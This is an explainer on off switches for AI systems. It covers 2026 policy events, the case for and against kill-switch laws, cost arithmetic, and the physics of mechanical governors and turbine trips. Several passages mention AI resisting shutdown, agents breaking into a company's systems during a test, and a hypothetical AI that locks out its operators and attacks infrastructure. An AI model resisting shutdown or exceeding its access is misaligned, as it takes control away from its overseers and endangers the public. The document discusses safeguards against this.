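# Off switches for AI systems: whether to build them, and how they differ from mechanical safety governors

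## What is an off switch, and what would it stop in an AI system?

An off switch is any means, prepared in advance, of stopping a system quickly and keeping it stopped. The most familiar industrial example is the emergency stop on a factory machine, typically a red mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), an off switch is usually called a "kill switch", a term journalists and legislators apply to anything from a power cut at a data centre to a software rule that blocks a single user. Two engineering traditions are relevant to whether powerful AI systems should have such a switch and what it would have to consist of. One is the mechanical safety device, which contains no computer and acts on a physical quantity such as speed or pressure. The other is the stop command that travels through the same kind of networked software as the system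 it has to stop.

*Safety of machinery* (2006), a since-replaced edition of the International Organization for Standardization's emergency-stop standard, sets the requirements for the factory button. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, which must override every other function in every operating mode. The operator should not have to weigh the consequences before pressing. The machine then loses power, either at once (stop category 0) or after braking to a standstill (stop category 1). The button latches mechanically, and no start command works until a person resets the button by hand where it was pressed. The reset allows a restart but does not start the machine.

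A request to stop a large AI model looks different. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government directing it to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all its customers to comply, while its other models stayed available. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* says both models were disabled for everyone because there was no way to separate US users from the rest. People at the company worked out what the letter required, and the company withdrew access through its own controls rather than with a button.

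The effects reached well beyond chat users. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for internal tools, customer workflows and code-management systems that called the models automatically, and to check whether any alias or fallback setting still pointed to them. It also noted that the two products share one underlying model, with certain safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. On a factory floor, uncertainty about what a shutdown covers would count as a design fault. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the later edition of the ISO standard, includes the rule that anyone standing at an emergency stop must be able to identify which machines it covers.

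The question became urgent in 2026 because AI agents accessed real systems without permission, most prominently in July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Legislators in Washington proposed mandatory shutdown capabilities that month, and The Indian Express (2026) reported that California's governor ordered experts to study them in September. The break-in probably did not prompt the federal bill, since Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just before Hugging Face breach AI kill switch bill was introduced* (2026) notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

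### What there is to stop

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of AI safety research priorities, distinguishes three things that people often conflate. An AI model is a program that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. An AI agent makes plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. The paper defines an off switch as a mechanism for effectively shutting down a system, but this definition doesn't specify which parts of the system have to stop.

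The most durable part of an AI system is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in a large file that does nothing on its own. Running the model, called inference, means loading the weights into chips' memory and computing an output for each request. Cutting power to the chips stops inference but leaves the file on disk, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can start the model again. A training run is the earlier process that produces the weights. Many chips adjust the weights together, often for weeks or months, and save copies at intervals, so an interrupted run usually leaves a usable but unfinished model. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require developers to be able to stop inference, cut off user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down,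 but it does not mention training runs.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe an agent as a language model joined to external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. A surrounding program, called the harness, sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model returns a proposed action, the harness carries it out and reports the result, and the cycle repeats. Some agents can also create sub-agents for parts of a task, and a stop that reaches only the first agent may leave the sub-agents running.

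An agent needs credentials to act on anything outside itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to count four kinds of credential as part of an agent's potential "blast radius": API keys, which identify a program to an online service; OAuth grants, through which users let a program act on their accounts; SSH keys, which give access to remote computers; and active login sessions. The NCSC also advises organisations to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, if necessary by restricting its network access and its communication with the infrastructure that runs the model.

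In *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, a newspaper explainer of September 2026, the law professor Thinh Nguyen compares the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and script. If one developer cuts off its model, the harness can continue with another developer's model. Nguyen concludes that stopping the agent requires shutting down the harness, which may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can sit on several computers at once. He is right that losing one model need not end an agent's activity, but a second developer will normally require a valid key too, so revoking keys can close that route without anyone finding the harness. His argument is strongest where the replacement model runs on hardware that the agent's operator controls, because the operator then needs no outside provider's permission.

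Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has already done. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and somebody has to find out whether the money has moved.

How hard a model is to stop also depends on where its copies are. Users reach a hosted model over a network, while the weights stay on machines that the developer controls or rents. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are hosted models, which is why one company could withdraw them from every customer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. According to Mondaq, the simple case is disconnecting users from a data centre or closing the data centre, and this covers nearly all current AI. Stopping software on a customer's own device requires some form of remote access, which the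 owner can disable. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down," Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point said in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

Even a hosted model seldom runs in one place. The Indian Express notes that the supporting infrastructure spans multiple data centres, with backup systems meant to keep work going during an outage. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, whom the September explainer also quotes, thinks that stopping AI in a single building or data centre "could be trivially easy", by pulling a plug or blocking the Internet connection. A large hosted model, however, may be running at many sites.

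### Throttling, suspending, shutting down and deleting

Congressman Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), described the proposed duty as keeping the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". These three acts differ from one another and from deletion.

Throttling slows a system or narrows its use without stopping it. The developer may allow fewer requests per minute, admit fewer users or assign fewer chips. Disabling a single capability, such as web access, is a related partial measure. Suspending halts the activity but keeps everything ready to resume with one command. Shutting down ends the running processes and removes the resources they need, so the system must be deliberately restarted before it can return to service. Deleting destroys the weights, and is the only one of the four that nobody can reverse, provided that no other copy exists.

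The US House of Representatives bill lists suspending and shutting down as separate measures but defines neither. Machine safety standards distinguish between stops that leave power available and stops that remove it. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* describes stop category 2 in the American standard for industrial machinery as a controlled stop that leaves power available to the moving parts. A suspended AI system resembles a machine stopped this way. The ISO standard accepts only categories 0 and 1 as emergency stops, because both end with the power removed. By that measure, suspension is a weak way to stop a system that one has reason to distrust, particularly if its credentials remain valid and other software can resume it.

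A slower stop is sometimes safer, however. Song and colleagues point out that some tasks, such as driving, have to pass to another system when the AI stops. Category 1 stops address the same concern in factories, where a heavy machine may need power to brake. The bill allows for this too. It lists the transfer of dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI, and it requires the government to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

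The bill's measures do not include deleting the model. A company under an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the records of what the system did. This is sensible because investigators need the evidence and a mistaken order can then be reversed. But a working model still exists after the shutdown, and whether it stays off depends on who can access the weights.

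### The five steps of an off switch

A summary of the 2015 emergency-stop standard, iTeh Standards' *EN ISO 13850:2015* (2015), divides the equipment into input, processing and output elements. For comparing a fuse with a data centre, a division into five steps is more useful:

1. Something detects a danger.
2. Someone or something decides that the danger warrants a stop.
3. A signal travels from the point of decision to the system.
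4. An actuator, the part that carries out the stop, removes something the system needs, such as current, fuel, network access or a credential.
5. The system stays stopped until an authorised person releases it.

| Step | Household fuse | Factory emergency stop | Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Excess current heats a metal strip | A person sees the danger | The government believes it has learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
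| Decision | The strip's melting point, which the manufacturer chose | The same person decides to press | Officials issue a directive; the company decides how to comply |
| Signal | None needed, as the strip is part of the circuit | The button opens a control circuit | A letter, then instructions inside the company |
| Actuator | The melted strip leaves a gap in the circuit | A switch or clutch cuts the motor's power | The company disables customer access |
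| Staying stopped | Until someone fits a new fuse | Until someone resets the latched button | While the company keeps access closed |

In a fuse, one strip of metal performs the first four steps, so there is no message to delay or intercept. With an AI system, different parties carry out the steps. The July bill would keep that arrangement. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Department of Homeland Security could order a stop but would have no direct access to a developer's servers, and the developer would carry out the order.

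The AI case also has a complication that the other two lack, because an AI system might actively prevent humans from shutting it down, whereas a motor does not respond to the prospect of losing its power. Song and colleagues list such resistance among the open problems for off switches. Researchers call a system corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it.

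### Terms from safety engineering

Older engineering has several terms for devices that handle these steps in particular ways. A governor keeps a machine within a limit by sensing a quantity and acting on the machine directly. In a pressure cooker with a weighted valve, steam above a certain pressure lifts the weight and escapes, then the weight drops back and cooking continues. A trip is an automatic stop that fires when a limit is passed and stays in force until a person resets it. Household circuit breakers and fuses are both trips, though a person resets a fuse by replacing it. An interlock physically prevents an action unless a stated condition holds. For example, a microwave oven cannot heat while its door is open, because the open door breaks the supply circuit. Such devices can be non-computerised, meaning that they have no processor or program and are built from mechanical, hydraulic,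 magnetic or hardwired electrical parts.

A device is fail-safe if its own failure, or the loss of its power or signal, leaves the system in the safe state. On many gas cookers, the flame heats a sensor, which generates a current that holds the gas valve open. If the flame goes out or the sensor breaks, the current stops and a spring closes the valve. A smoke alarm with a flat battery is not fail-safe, because it stays silent during a fire. Under a related rule in the ISO standard, if an emergency stop develops a fault, producing the stop command takes priority over keeping that command in force until somebody resets it.

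A drawback of fail-safe design is the spurious trip, a stop that fires when there is no danger. For example, a worn sensor can shut off the gas to a burner that is still lit. This is a nuisance in a kitchen, but in ITPro's report Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that an AI shutdown with too aggressive a trigger could disrupt many businesses' workflows overnight and do economic harm. Adding a second protection may help less than expected because of common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several protections at once. Many pressure cookers have a safety plug in case the valve clogs, but foaming food can block both.

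In computing, a control plane is the software through which operators start, stop and configure other software. A phone app that runs a home's lights and heating is a small example. If the app or its provider's server fails, the lights stay as they were, and the householder has to use the wall switch. For a hosted AI model, the signal and the actuator are usually part of a control plane, so a stop command relies on software, networks and credentials much like those that the model's own agents use. The nearest equivalent of the wall switch is the data centre's electricity supply.

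## Should powerful AI systems be built with an off switch?

The mathematician Alan Turing (1951) raised the idea of cutting the power to intelligent machines in *Can digital computers think?*, a BBC radio talk. He imagined machines that might think more intelligently than people, and said people might keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". He said this in passing, while making the point that humanity would feel humbled even so. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* reads the remark as a joke with some common sense in it, which makes Turing a weak authority for the off switch.

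In the same talk, Turing accepted that a machine can do only what people order it to do, but he denied that those people must know what the results will be (Jones, 2004, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*). If he was right, careful programming alone cannot rule out unwelcome results, and people need some way to intervene after the machine has started.

### Arguments for building one

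In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), explained why people might intervene too late. Machines already performed some tasks much faster than people, so an operator might understand what a machine was doing only after it had finished. "We may not know, until too late, when to turn it off," he wrote. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because they no longer sense their body's position.

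In his other example, the problem is a lack of information and has little to do with speed. The owner of a bottle factory has an off switch but runs the factory at maximum output, and unsold stock bankrupts him before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener's warning therefore supports building more than a manual off switch, because a switch that waits for a person to notice the danger would fail in both his examples, whereas a trip that senses the danger itself might not. Wiener himself concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. But developers have no reliable way to verify the purposes of a large AI model, and the less sure they are of them, the more useful it is to be able to stop the model. They therefore still need switches, even though a critic could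 read Wiener's conclusion as a reason to work only on purposes.

A second argument for an off switch is that people can usually reverse a mistaken shutdown by restarting the system, but some harms are permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes recoverable disasters from three outcomes that humanity could not recover from: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over civilisation's course. If a mistaken shutdown lasts a day, it is reasonable to accept many of them to avoid one permanent harm.

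Sienicki and Sienicki also limit this argument in the same paper. They insist that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not establish the whole path, and that a claim about extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail. They add that humanity could lose its influence gradually, by delegating one decision after another to machines. An off switch would help little in that case, because people might never see a reason to press it.

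Waiting to add an off switch also creates practical problems. In 2016 the technology analyst Patrick Moorhead, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How to stop robots from taking over*, compared adding a kill switch later to designing a car first and its brakes afterwards. Once an AI system is in service, other software comes to rely on it, so with each year of use a shutdown would harm more people and more groups would oppose testing one. In *Couldn’t we just turn AGI off*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre expects that people may one day be no more able to turn off their AI systems than they are to turn off social media or the Internet.

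Procedures also take time to prepare. Lieu, the congressman behind the House bill, writes that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," citing the June directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The government used an export-control order, a trade instrument not designed for AI emergencies, and had no defined risk thresholds or intermediate options.

The June episode can also support the opposing argument, since Anthropic withdrew two models though no law required it to have a switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are already building emergency brakes. A developer that can already close access to a hosted model does not need years of warning to do so. The case for early design is stronger for features that are hard to add later, such as a command channel separate from the model's own network, or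 a stop that affects only some users, which Anthropic lacked in June.

Supporters also point to the precedent of other hazardous machines. In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, the campaign group ControlAI complains that AI has no emergency off-buttons like those on factory equipment. It proposes a set of procedures more than a physical switch, including regular drills such as a five-minute shutdown of all advanced AI services every six months. It cites the Moscow–Washington hotline, which operators test every hour so that it will work in a crisis.

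The factory stop is only a partial precedent for an AI off switch. It acts on a machine that stands in one place, usually in view of the person pressing the button, and neither is true of a large AI service. The precedent does support the principle that whoever runs a dangerous machine should be able to stop it and should check regularly that the stop works. ControlAI's drill would interrupt every user of these services twice a year, but people can prepare for a planned interruption, and without a test nobody knows whether the switch works.

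### Arguments against

Critics of the 2026 bills worry most that they would give false assurance. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, says a mandate could create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Companies would meet the government's requirement and stop there instead of competing to be safer. He also thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion.

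This worry is more serious because the switch might not work. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, told CNN that such a switch won't work in the long run. According to Axios, researchers do not yet know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them. A switch that worked only against small failures could do more harm than good if surviving those failures encouraged developers to build more powerful systems until one failed in a way the switch could not stop.

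Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, whom ITPro interviewed, concedes that a kill switch would not make AI secure by itself, but thinks it would set an emergency baseline for developers to meet. The two men use "baseline" to describe opposite effects, and which one follows depends largely on what else the rules require. The ISO standard on emergency stops for machines addresses the same problem by requiring that the button supplement guards and other safeguards, not replace them. A rule for AI could do the same. Hinton's doubt concerns the long run, and a kill switch that worked for only some years would still be useful during that time.

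Suddenly stopping an AI system can also cause harm. The law professor Thinh Nguyen co-wrote a Washington Examiner opinion piece that makes this objection, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). It opens with a scenario in which an AI has disabled air traffic control across the United States while planes are in the air, is trying to take down the electricity grid, and has changed the passwords on its own servers. According to the piece, the kill switch bills stem from science-fiction scenarios like this one, which are a bad basis for policy.

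The scenario is still useful because it identifies a case in which an ordinary stop command would probably fail. If the AI has locked its operators out, they need a method that does not rely on its servers' passwords, and more drastic methods will do more damage. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Nguyen maintains that only shutting down the whole Internet would guarantee that a kill switch worked. That would cut off hospitals, banks and the people trying to repair the damage, and it would be an absurd response to most emergencies. Guaranteeing a stop for an agent that can move to any computer is an extreme requirement, and developers can build stops for misused accounts and faulty models without meeting it.

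Even a narrow stop harms some people, though. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) links the danger of an abrupt shutdown to the close connections among power grids, financial systems and other critical infrastructure. Guccione adds that smaller companies are likely to depend on the same few frontier models and have fewer resources to spread across alternatives. These are good reasons to restrict who can trigger a stop and to prepare substitutes, but weaker reasons to have no switch, since a cyberattack, a bankruptcy or a power cut can also make a model unavailable without notice. Rehearsing for a deliberate shutdown better prepares a company for those events too.

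A law requiring off switches could also be too broad. On 16 September 2026 Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the US Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection defeats. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, Anews reported. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. Paul proposed that a bipartisan committee first study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused, saying that another study could cause further delay.

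A hospital can already stop using a prescription checker and have a pharmacist check by hand, so Paul's example is less troubling than it sounds. The burden would come from proving to a regulator that the switch exists and works, which could be substantial for thousands of harmless products and bring almost no benefit. Reason makes a similar complaint about American rules for commercial drones, blaming years of approvals and paperwork for the lack of a domestic industry. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against a badly drafted law than against switches. Kennedy described his bill as covering any "advanced AI model", and legislators would have to define that phrase narrowly enough to exclude Paul's examples. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Kevin Frazier, 2026) finds that the proposals are dangerously unclear about what a switch would shut off and when its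 use is justified.

Some critics do not think AI is dangerous enough to need special precautions. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, calls the fear of AI subjugating humanity "chimerical". He argues that people who expect an intelligent machine to seek power confuse intelligence with motivation. Humans want to dominate rivals because they evolved through competition, and a designed system need not share that history. He also thinks the scenario in which an AI causes harm by taking instructions too literally refutes itself. It assumes that engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. It also assumes that an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains could not understand what people meant.

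Pinker wrote that AI systems were restricted to problems requiring no stepwise or abstract reasoning, and that none had made a move toward taking over the lab. Both claims look dated after the July break-in at Hugging Face. His distinction between intelligence and motivation still holds, and it fits Thierer's account of the incident, in which the system did what it had been directed to do. But we still need a way to stop AI systems, because a system can do great damage without any wish to dominate.

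Pinker's essay also contains an argument for off switches. He credits the culture of safety in advanced societies with cutting deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents by more than 95 per cent since the first half of the twentieth century, through "countless regulations, devices, and design changes". An off switch is a safety device of this kind. He also imagines a computer that is malevolent, universally empowered, always on and tamperproof, and advises, "Don't build one." Following that advice means making sure that a powerful system can be turned off.

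### An illustrative calculation

A simple expected-cost calculation shows which of these disagreements matter most. None of the figures is an estimate. Suppose that the chance of an AI emergency is 1 in 1,000 each year, that an emergency would cause $1 trillion of harm, and that the switch has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it before the harm occurs. The expected saving is the product of the three:

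0.001 × 0.5 × $1 trillion = $500 million a year

Now suppose that the switch also causes a spurious shutdown once every five years, at a cost of $1 billion each time. That averages $200 million a year, so the switch comes out ahead by $300 million a year before the cost of building and testing it. The result changes with the chance that the switch works when needed:

| Chance that the switch works | Expected saving per year | Spurious shutdowns per year | Net result per year |
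|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $900 million | $200 million | $700 million gain |
| 50% | $500 million | $200 million | $300 million gain |
| 20% | $200 million | $200 million | Break-even |
| 10% | $100 million | $200 million | $100 million loss |
| 1% | $10 million | $200 million | $190 million loss |

The left-hand column gives the chance that the switch works in a real emergency, which can be far lower than its success rate in drills. Suppose the switch works 90 per cent of the time against a malfunction or a human misuser, but only 5 per cent of the time against an AI that has prepared for it. If the two kinds of emergency are equally common, the switch works 47.5 per cent of the time overall and gains $275 million a year. If nine emergencies in ten involve an AI that has prepared, it works 13.5 per cent of the time and loses $65 million a year. Hinton and Guccione could therefore agree about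 how well a switch works in each case and still disagree about its value, because they expect different emergencies.

The calculation can also include Thierer's worry about false assurance, because emergencies become more frequent if the switch makes developers careless. This is a serious objection to a mediocre switch, but much less so to a reliable one. If the switch works half the time, the whole gain disappears once the yearly chance of an emergency rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1.6 in 1,000. If it works 90 per cent of the time, the chance would have to reach 8 in 1,000.

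Pinker would dispute the first number, the yearly chance of an emergency. If it is 1 in 10,000, even a perfect switch saves only $100 million a year, half of what the spurious shutdowns cost. But if a narrower stop with a good backup system cut the cost of a spurious shutdown to $100 million, the yearly cost would fall to $20 million. Under the original assumptions, the switch would then need only a 2 per cent chance of working to pay for itself. These calculations leave out permanent outcomes such as extinction, which no dollar figure can adequately represent. Including them would favour the switch, provided that it had some real chance of preventing them.

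### Could stopping an AI system wrong it?

A moral objection remains, which can't be measured in money. If an AI system had experiences or interests of its own, stopping it might wrong the system itself. Philosophers call a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake a moral patient. They disagree about whether any AI could be one and what evidence would show it.

In 1960, Wiener described the relation between people and intelligent machines as a moral problem very close to that of slavery. He granted that slavery is bad because it is cruel, but he was concerned with a different difficulty. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and no slave can be completely both. Wiener was warning owners that they could lose control, and his argument does not show that a machine has interests that a shutdown could harm.

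Even if some AI systems are moral patients, the objection succeeds only if being stopped is bad for the system, and bad enough to outweigh the danger to everyone else. The difference between halting and deleting matters here because a halted model can run again. If the operators also save the agent's working memory, it can resume its task where it left off. This kind of pause looks more like anaesthesia than death, but the comparison is uncertain because nobody knows whether an AI's interests, if it has any, belong to the weights or to each run.

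If an AI system's interests belong to each run, the objection applies to far more than emergency stops. Ordinary use ends enormous numbers of runs every day, whenever a conversation closes or a task finishes. Someone who thinks ending a run is a grave wrong has to object to nearly all commercial use of AI, and emergency shutdowns would be a tiny share of the runs ended. The objection is also hard to reconcile with how societies treat humans, whose interests nobody doubts. Societies quarantine people with dangerous infections, for a limited time and under legal safeguards, because the risk to others justifies it.

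Deletion is harder to defend on these grounds, because it removes any chance of correcting a mistake about the system's moral status. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the models' possible welfare and their value to users and researchers. Anthropic also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed, but it did not promise to act on them. The commitment is compatible with an off switch, because it does not require Anthropic to keep old models running.

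Preserving weights creates a safety risk, however. Thieves may particularly want a model that proved dangerous enough to shut down. The developer has to guard the file for as long as it exists, and may be unable to if it goes bankrupt. Deleting every copy would remove that risk, but it would also destroy evidence that investigators need. For an open-weight model, it makes little difference whether the developer keeps or deletes its own copy.

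## How does a mechanical governor stop a machine without a computer?

The value of an off switch depends largely on how likely it is to work in a real emergency. Since the eighteenth century, engineers have tried to improve those odds for steam engines, boilers, lifts and turbines, mostly with devices that have no computer. In the simplest of these, the motion or pressure that signals danger also moves the part that counters it.

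### Watt's centrifugal governor

James Watt fitted a centrifugal governor to a steam engine in 1788. Millers already used similar devices in windmills. The engine turns a vertical spindle through a belt, and two heavy balls hang from the top of the spindle on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again.

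The angle of the arms follows from the forces on one ball. Suppose that the ball has mass m, that the arm has length ℓ and negligible weight, and that the hinge sits on the spindle's axis. If the arm makes an angle θ with the vertical, the ball travels in a circle of radius ℓ sin θ. At a speed of ω radians per second, it needs an inward force of mω²ℓ sin θ to stay on that circle. The tension T in the arm has to provide this force and also hold up the ball's weight:

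Horizontally: T sin θ = mω²ℓ sin θ

Vertically: T cos θ = mg

The horizontal equation gives T = mω²ℓ once the ball has swung out. Putting that into the vertical equation gives:

cos θ = g/(ω²ℓ)

The ball's mass cancels out, so a heavy ball settles at the same angle as a light one. But the heavy ball moves the linkage with more force, which helps overcome friction in the valve.

With arms 0.3 metres long, the angle is about 34 degrees at 60 revolutions a minute and about 47 degrees at 66. This 10 per cent rise in speed lifts the balls about 4 centimetres, which partly closes the steam valve. Below about 55 revolutions a minute, the balls hang straight down and the valve stays fully open, so the formula has no solution.

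As in a fuse, the same parts detect the condition, determine the response and carry it out. The height of the balls indicates the speed, the shape of the linkage determines how much steam each height allows, and the arms move the valve directly. Changing the set speed requires altering the metal parts.

### What Maxwell showed about stability

Watt's governor lets an engine's speed vary slightly with its load. If a factory disconnects half its machines, the engine needs less steam. The linkage admits less steam only while the balls are higher, and the balls stay higher only while the engine runs faster, so the engine settles at a slightly higher speed.

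In *On Governors* (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell called devices with this permanent error "moderators". He reserved "governor" for a device that keeps adjusting the machine as long as its speed is wrong. The Clerk Maxwell Foundation notes that Watt's flying balls are strictly a moderator by that definition, though the wider use of "governor" has survived.

England had more than 75,000 governors by 1868, according to *Feedback Control*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Illinois. Their inventors wanted them to correct errors quickly, but a governor can be too responsive. Maxwell described one, built by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin, whose strength the user could adjust. As the user made the correction more and more rapid, the governor eventually broke into "a dancing motion" and the main shaft began to jerk. This happens because the moving parts have inertia. The governor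 is still braking after the speed has returned to normal, so the machine slows too much, and the same error follows in the other direction.

Maxwell wrote equations for the machine and its governor together and worked out what would happen after a small disturbance. It can grow steadily, die away steadily, or become an oscillation whose swings either grow or shrink. A good governor allows only disturbances that shrink. In mathematical terms, the disturbance is a sum of terms that vary as e to the power nt, where t is time and each n is a root of an equation that describes the machine. The disturbance dies away if every n has a negative real part. For Jenkin's governor, this requires:

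(F/M + Y/B) × Y/B > G/B

Here M is the inertia of the machine and B is the inertia of the governor's moving part. F is the strength of the response to excess speed, G is the braking on the machine for each unit the part moves, and Y is the viscous drag on that part.

Raising G strengthens the correction but makes the condition harder to meet, while raising Y makes it easier. For example, if M, B and F all equal 1, Y must be more than about 0.62 when G is 1, and more than 1 when G is 2. Maxwell's practical remedy was to hang the governor's weight in a viscous liquid, which resists quick movements but has little effect on slow ones.

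James Clerk Maxwell could not find the complete conditions for stability in more complicated governors and hoped that mathematicians would take up the problem. Edward Routh found a general test for stability in 1876, and Adolf Hurwitz found an equivalent one in 1895. Their work applies to any system that corrects itself by feedback. A purely mechanical protection can therefore be badly designed, and a stronger one can be worse than a weaker one.

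### The overspeed trip

A governor keeps an engine running at a steady speed, but it cannot protect the engine if the governor itself fails. If the drive belt breaks in Watt's design, the balls drop as they would if the engine had slowed, so the steam valve opens fully. A power-station turbine therefore has a separate trip mechanism, which closes its own set of valves to stop the turbine.

The connection to the electricity grid normally holds a turbine and its generator at a fixed speed. If the connection breaks, steam keeps driving the turbine with almost nothing to resist it, and the speed climbs within seconds. The force on each blade grows with the square of the speed. According to the insurer AEGIS (2022), a single blade in the last stage of a large turbine can exert more than 300,000 pounds of force (about 1.3 million newtons) at normal speed. Well above that speed, blades can break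 off and fly through the casing. The Electric Power Research Institute's guide *Turbine Overspeed Trip Modernization* (2006) says an operator is extremely unlikely to be able to step in soon enough.

Most plants at that time still relied on a mechanical trip as the last protection. Its sensor is a small weight, often called a bolt, mounted off-centre in the turbine's shaft. A spring holds the weight in until m·r·ω² exceeds the spring's force, and then the weight flies out. Here m is the weight's mass, r is the distance from the shaft's axis to the weight's centre of mass, and ω is the shaft's angular speed.

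A spring has to supply about 49 newtons to hold a 50-gram weight 10 millimetres from the axis of rotation at 3,000 revolutions a minute, and about 60 newtons at 3,300. If the rated speed is 3,000, a 60-newton spring will release the weight at about 110 per cent of that speed, which is a typical setting.

As the weight moves outward, the force needed to hold it grows. At 3,300 revolutions a minute, each extra millimetre from the axis adds about 6 newtons. If the spring's pull rises by only 3 newtons per millimetre, the weight goes all the way out at once. The weight therefore rests only fully in or fully out, whereas a governor's balls rest at a different position for every speed, which makes them suitable for regulating it.

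By the same arithmetic, the weight does not slip back as soon as the speed dips. If it has travelled 5 millimetres, the spring pulls with 75 newtons, and the weight returns only when the speed falls to about 3,020 revolutions a minute. Real turbines behave similarly. General Electric's *Testing of the Overspeed Trip System* (1974) warns that operators cannot reset the trip valve above about 102 per cent of rated speed and may damage the mechanism if they try.

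When the weight flies out, it strikes a trigger that opens a valve and drains oil from a hydraulic line. Pressure in that line has been holding the turbine's stop valves open against strong springs. As the pressure falls, the springs close the stop valves with help from the steam flow, and the turbine coasts to a halt.

The turbine keeps accelerating until the valves have closed. *Turbine Overspeed Systems and Required Response Times* (Taylor and Smith, 2009) gives the example of a 22-megawatt turbine that trips at 4,250 revolutions a minute. At that speed the rotor stores about 74.7 megajoules of energy. Steam adds another 5.5 megajoules in the quarter of a second before the valves begin to move, and 7.7 in the 0.7 seconds they take to close. Steam already inside the turbine adds 0.7 more. Together these raise the stored energy by about 19 per cent and the speed by about 9 per cent, to roughly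 4,630 revolutions a minute.

A smaller turbine can leave less time. In the same paper, a delay of 0.3 seconds before the valves start to close would take a 5.2-megawatt machine past 127 per cent of its rated speed, the limit that the American Petroleum Institute's standard sets for a turbine that suddenly loses everything attached to its shaft. Engineers therefore have to choose the trip speed and the closing time together.

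### Boilers, lifts, trains and reactors

A boiler's safety valve works like the weighted valve on a pressure cooker, usually with a spring in place of the weight. Steam lifts a disc off an opening when the pressure multiplied by the disc's area exceeds the spring's force. With a disc of 10 square centimetres and a spring force of 1,000 newtons, the valve opens when the steam pressure is 10 bar above the pressure outside. The fire keeps burning while the valve is open, so the valve has to release steam at least as fast as the boiler can make it.

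In a lift, a rope that moves with the car turns a governor, which acts at two speeds. *Tripped overspeed governor electrical switch*, a report by Technical Safety BC, the safety regulator in British Columbia, Canada, describes how this works. If the car exceeds its rated speed, a switch opens the safety circuit and applies the brake on the drive motor. If the car goes faster still, the governor's jaws grab the rope. The car's own motion then pulls a lifting arm against the stationary rope, which engages the car's safeties. These grip the guide rails, typically at 15 to 25 per cent above rated speed. People may still need help after a safe stop, as in the incident the report covers, in Coquitlam, where the switch tripped and trapped a passenger in the car.

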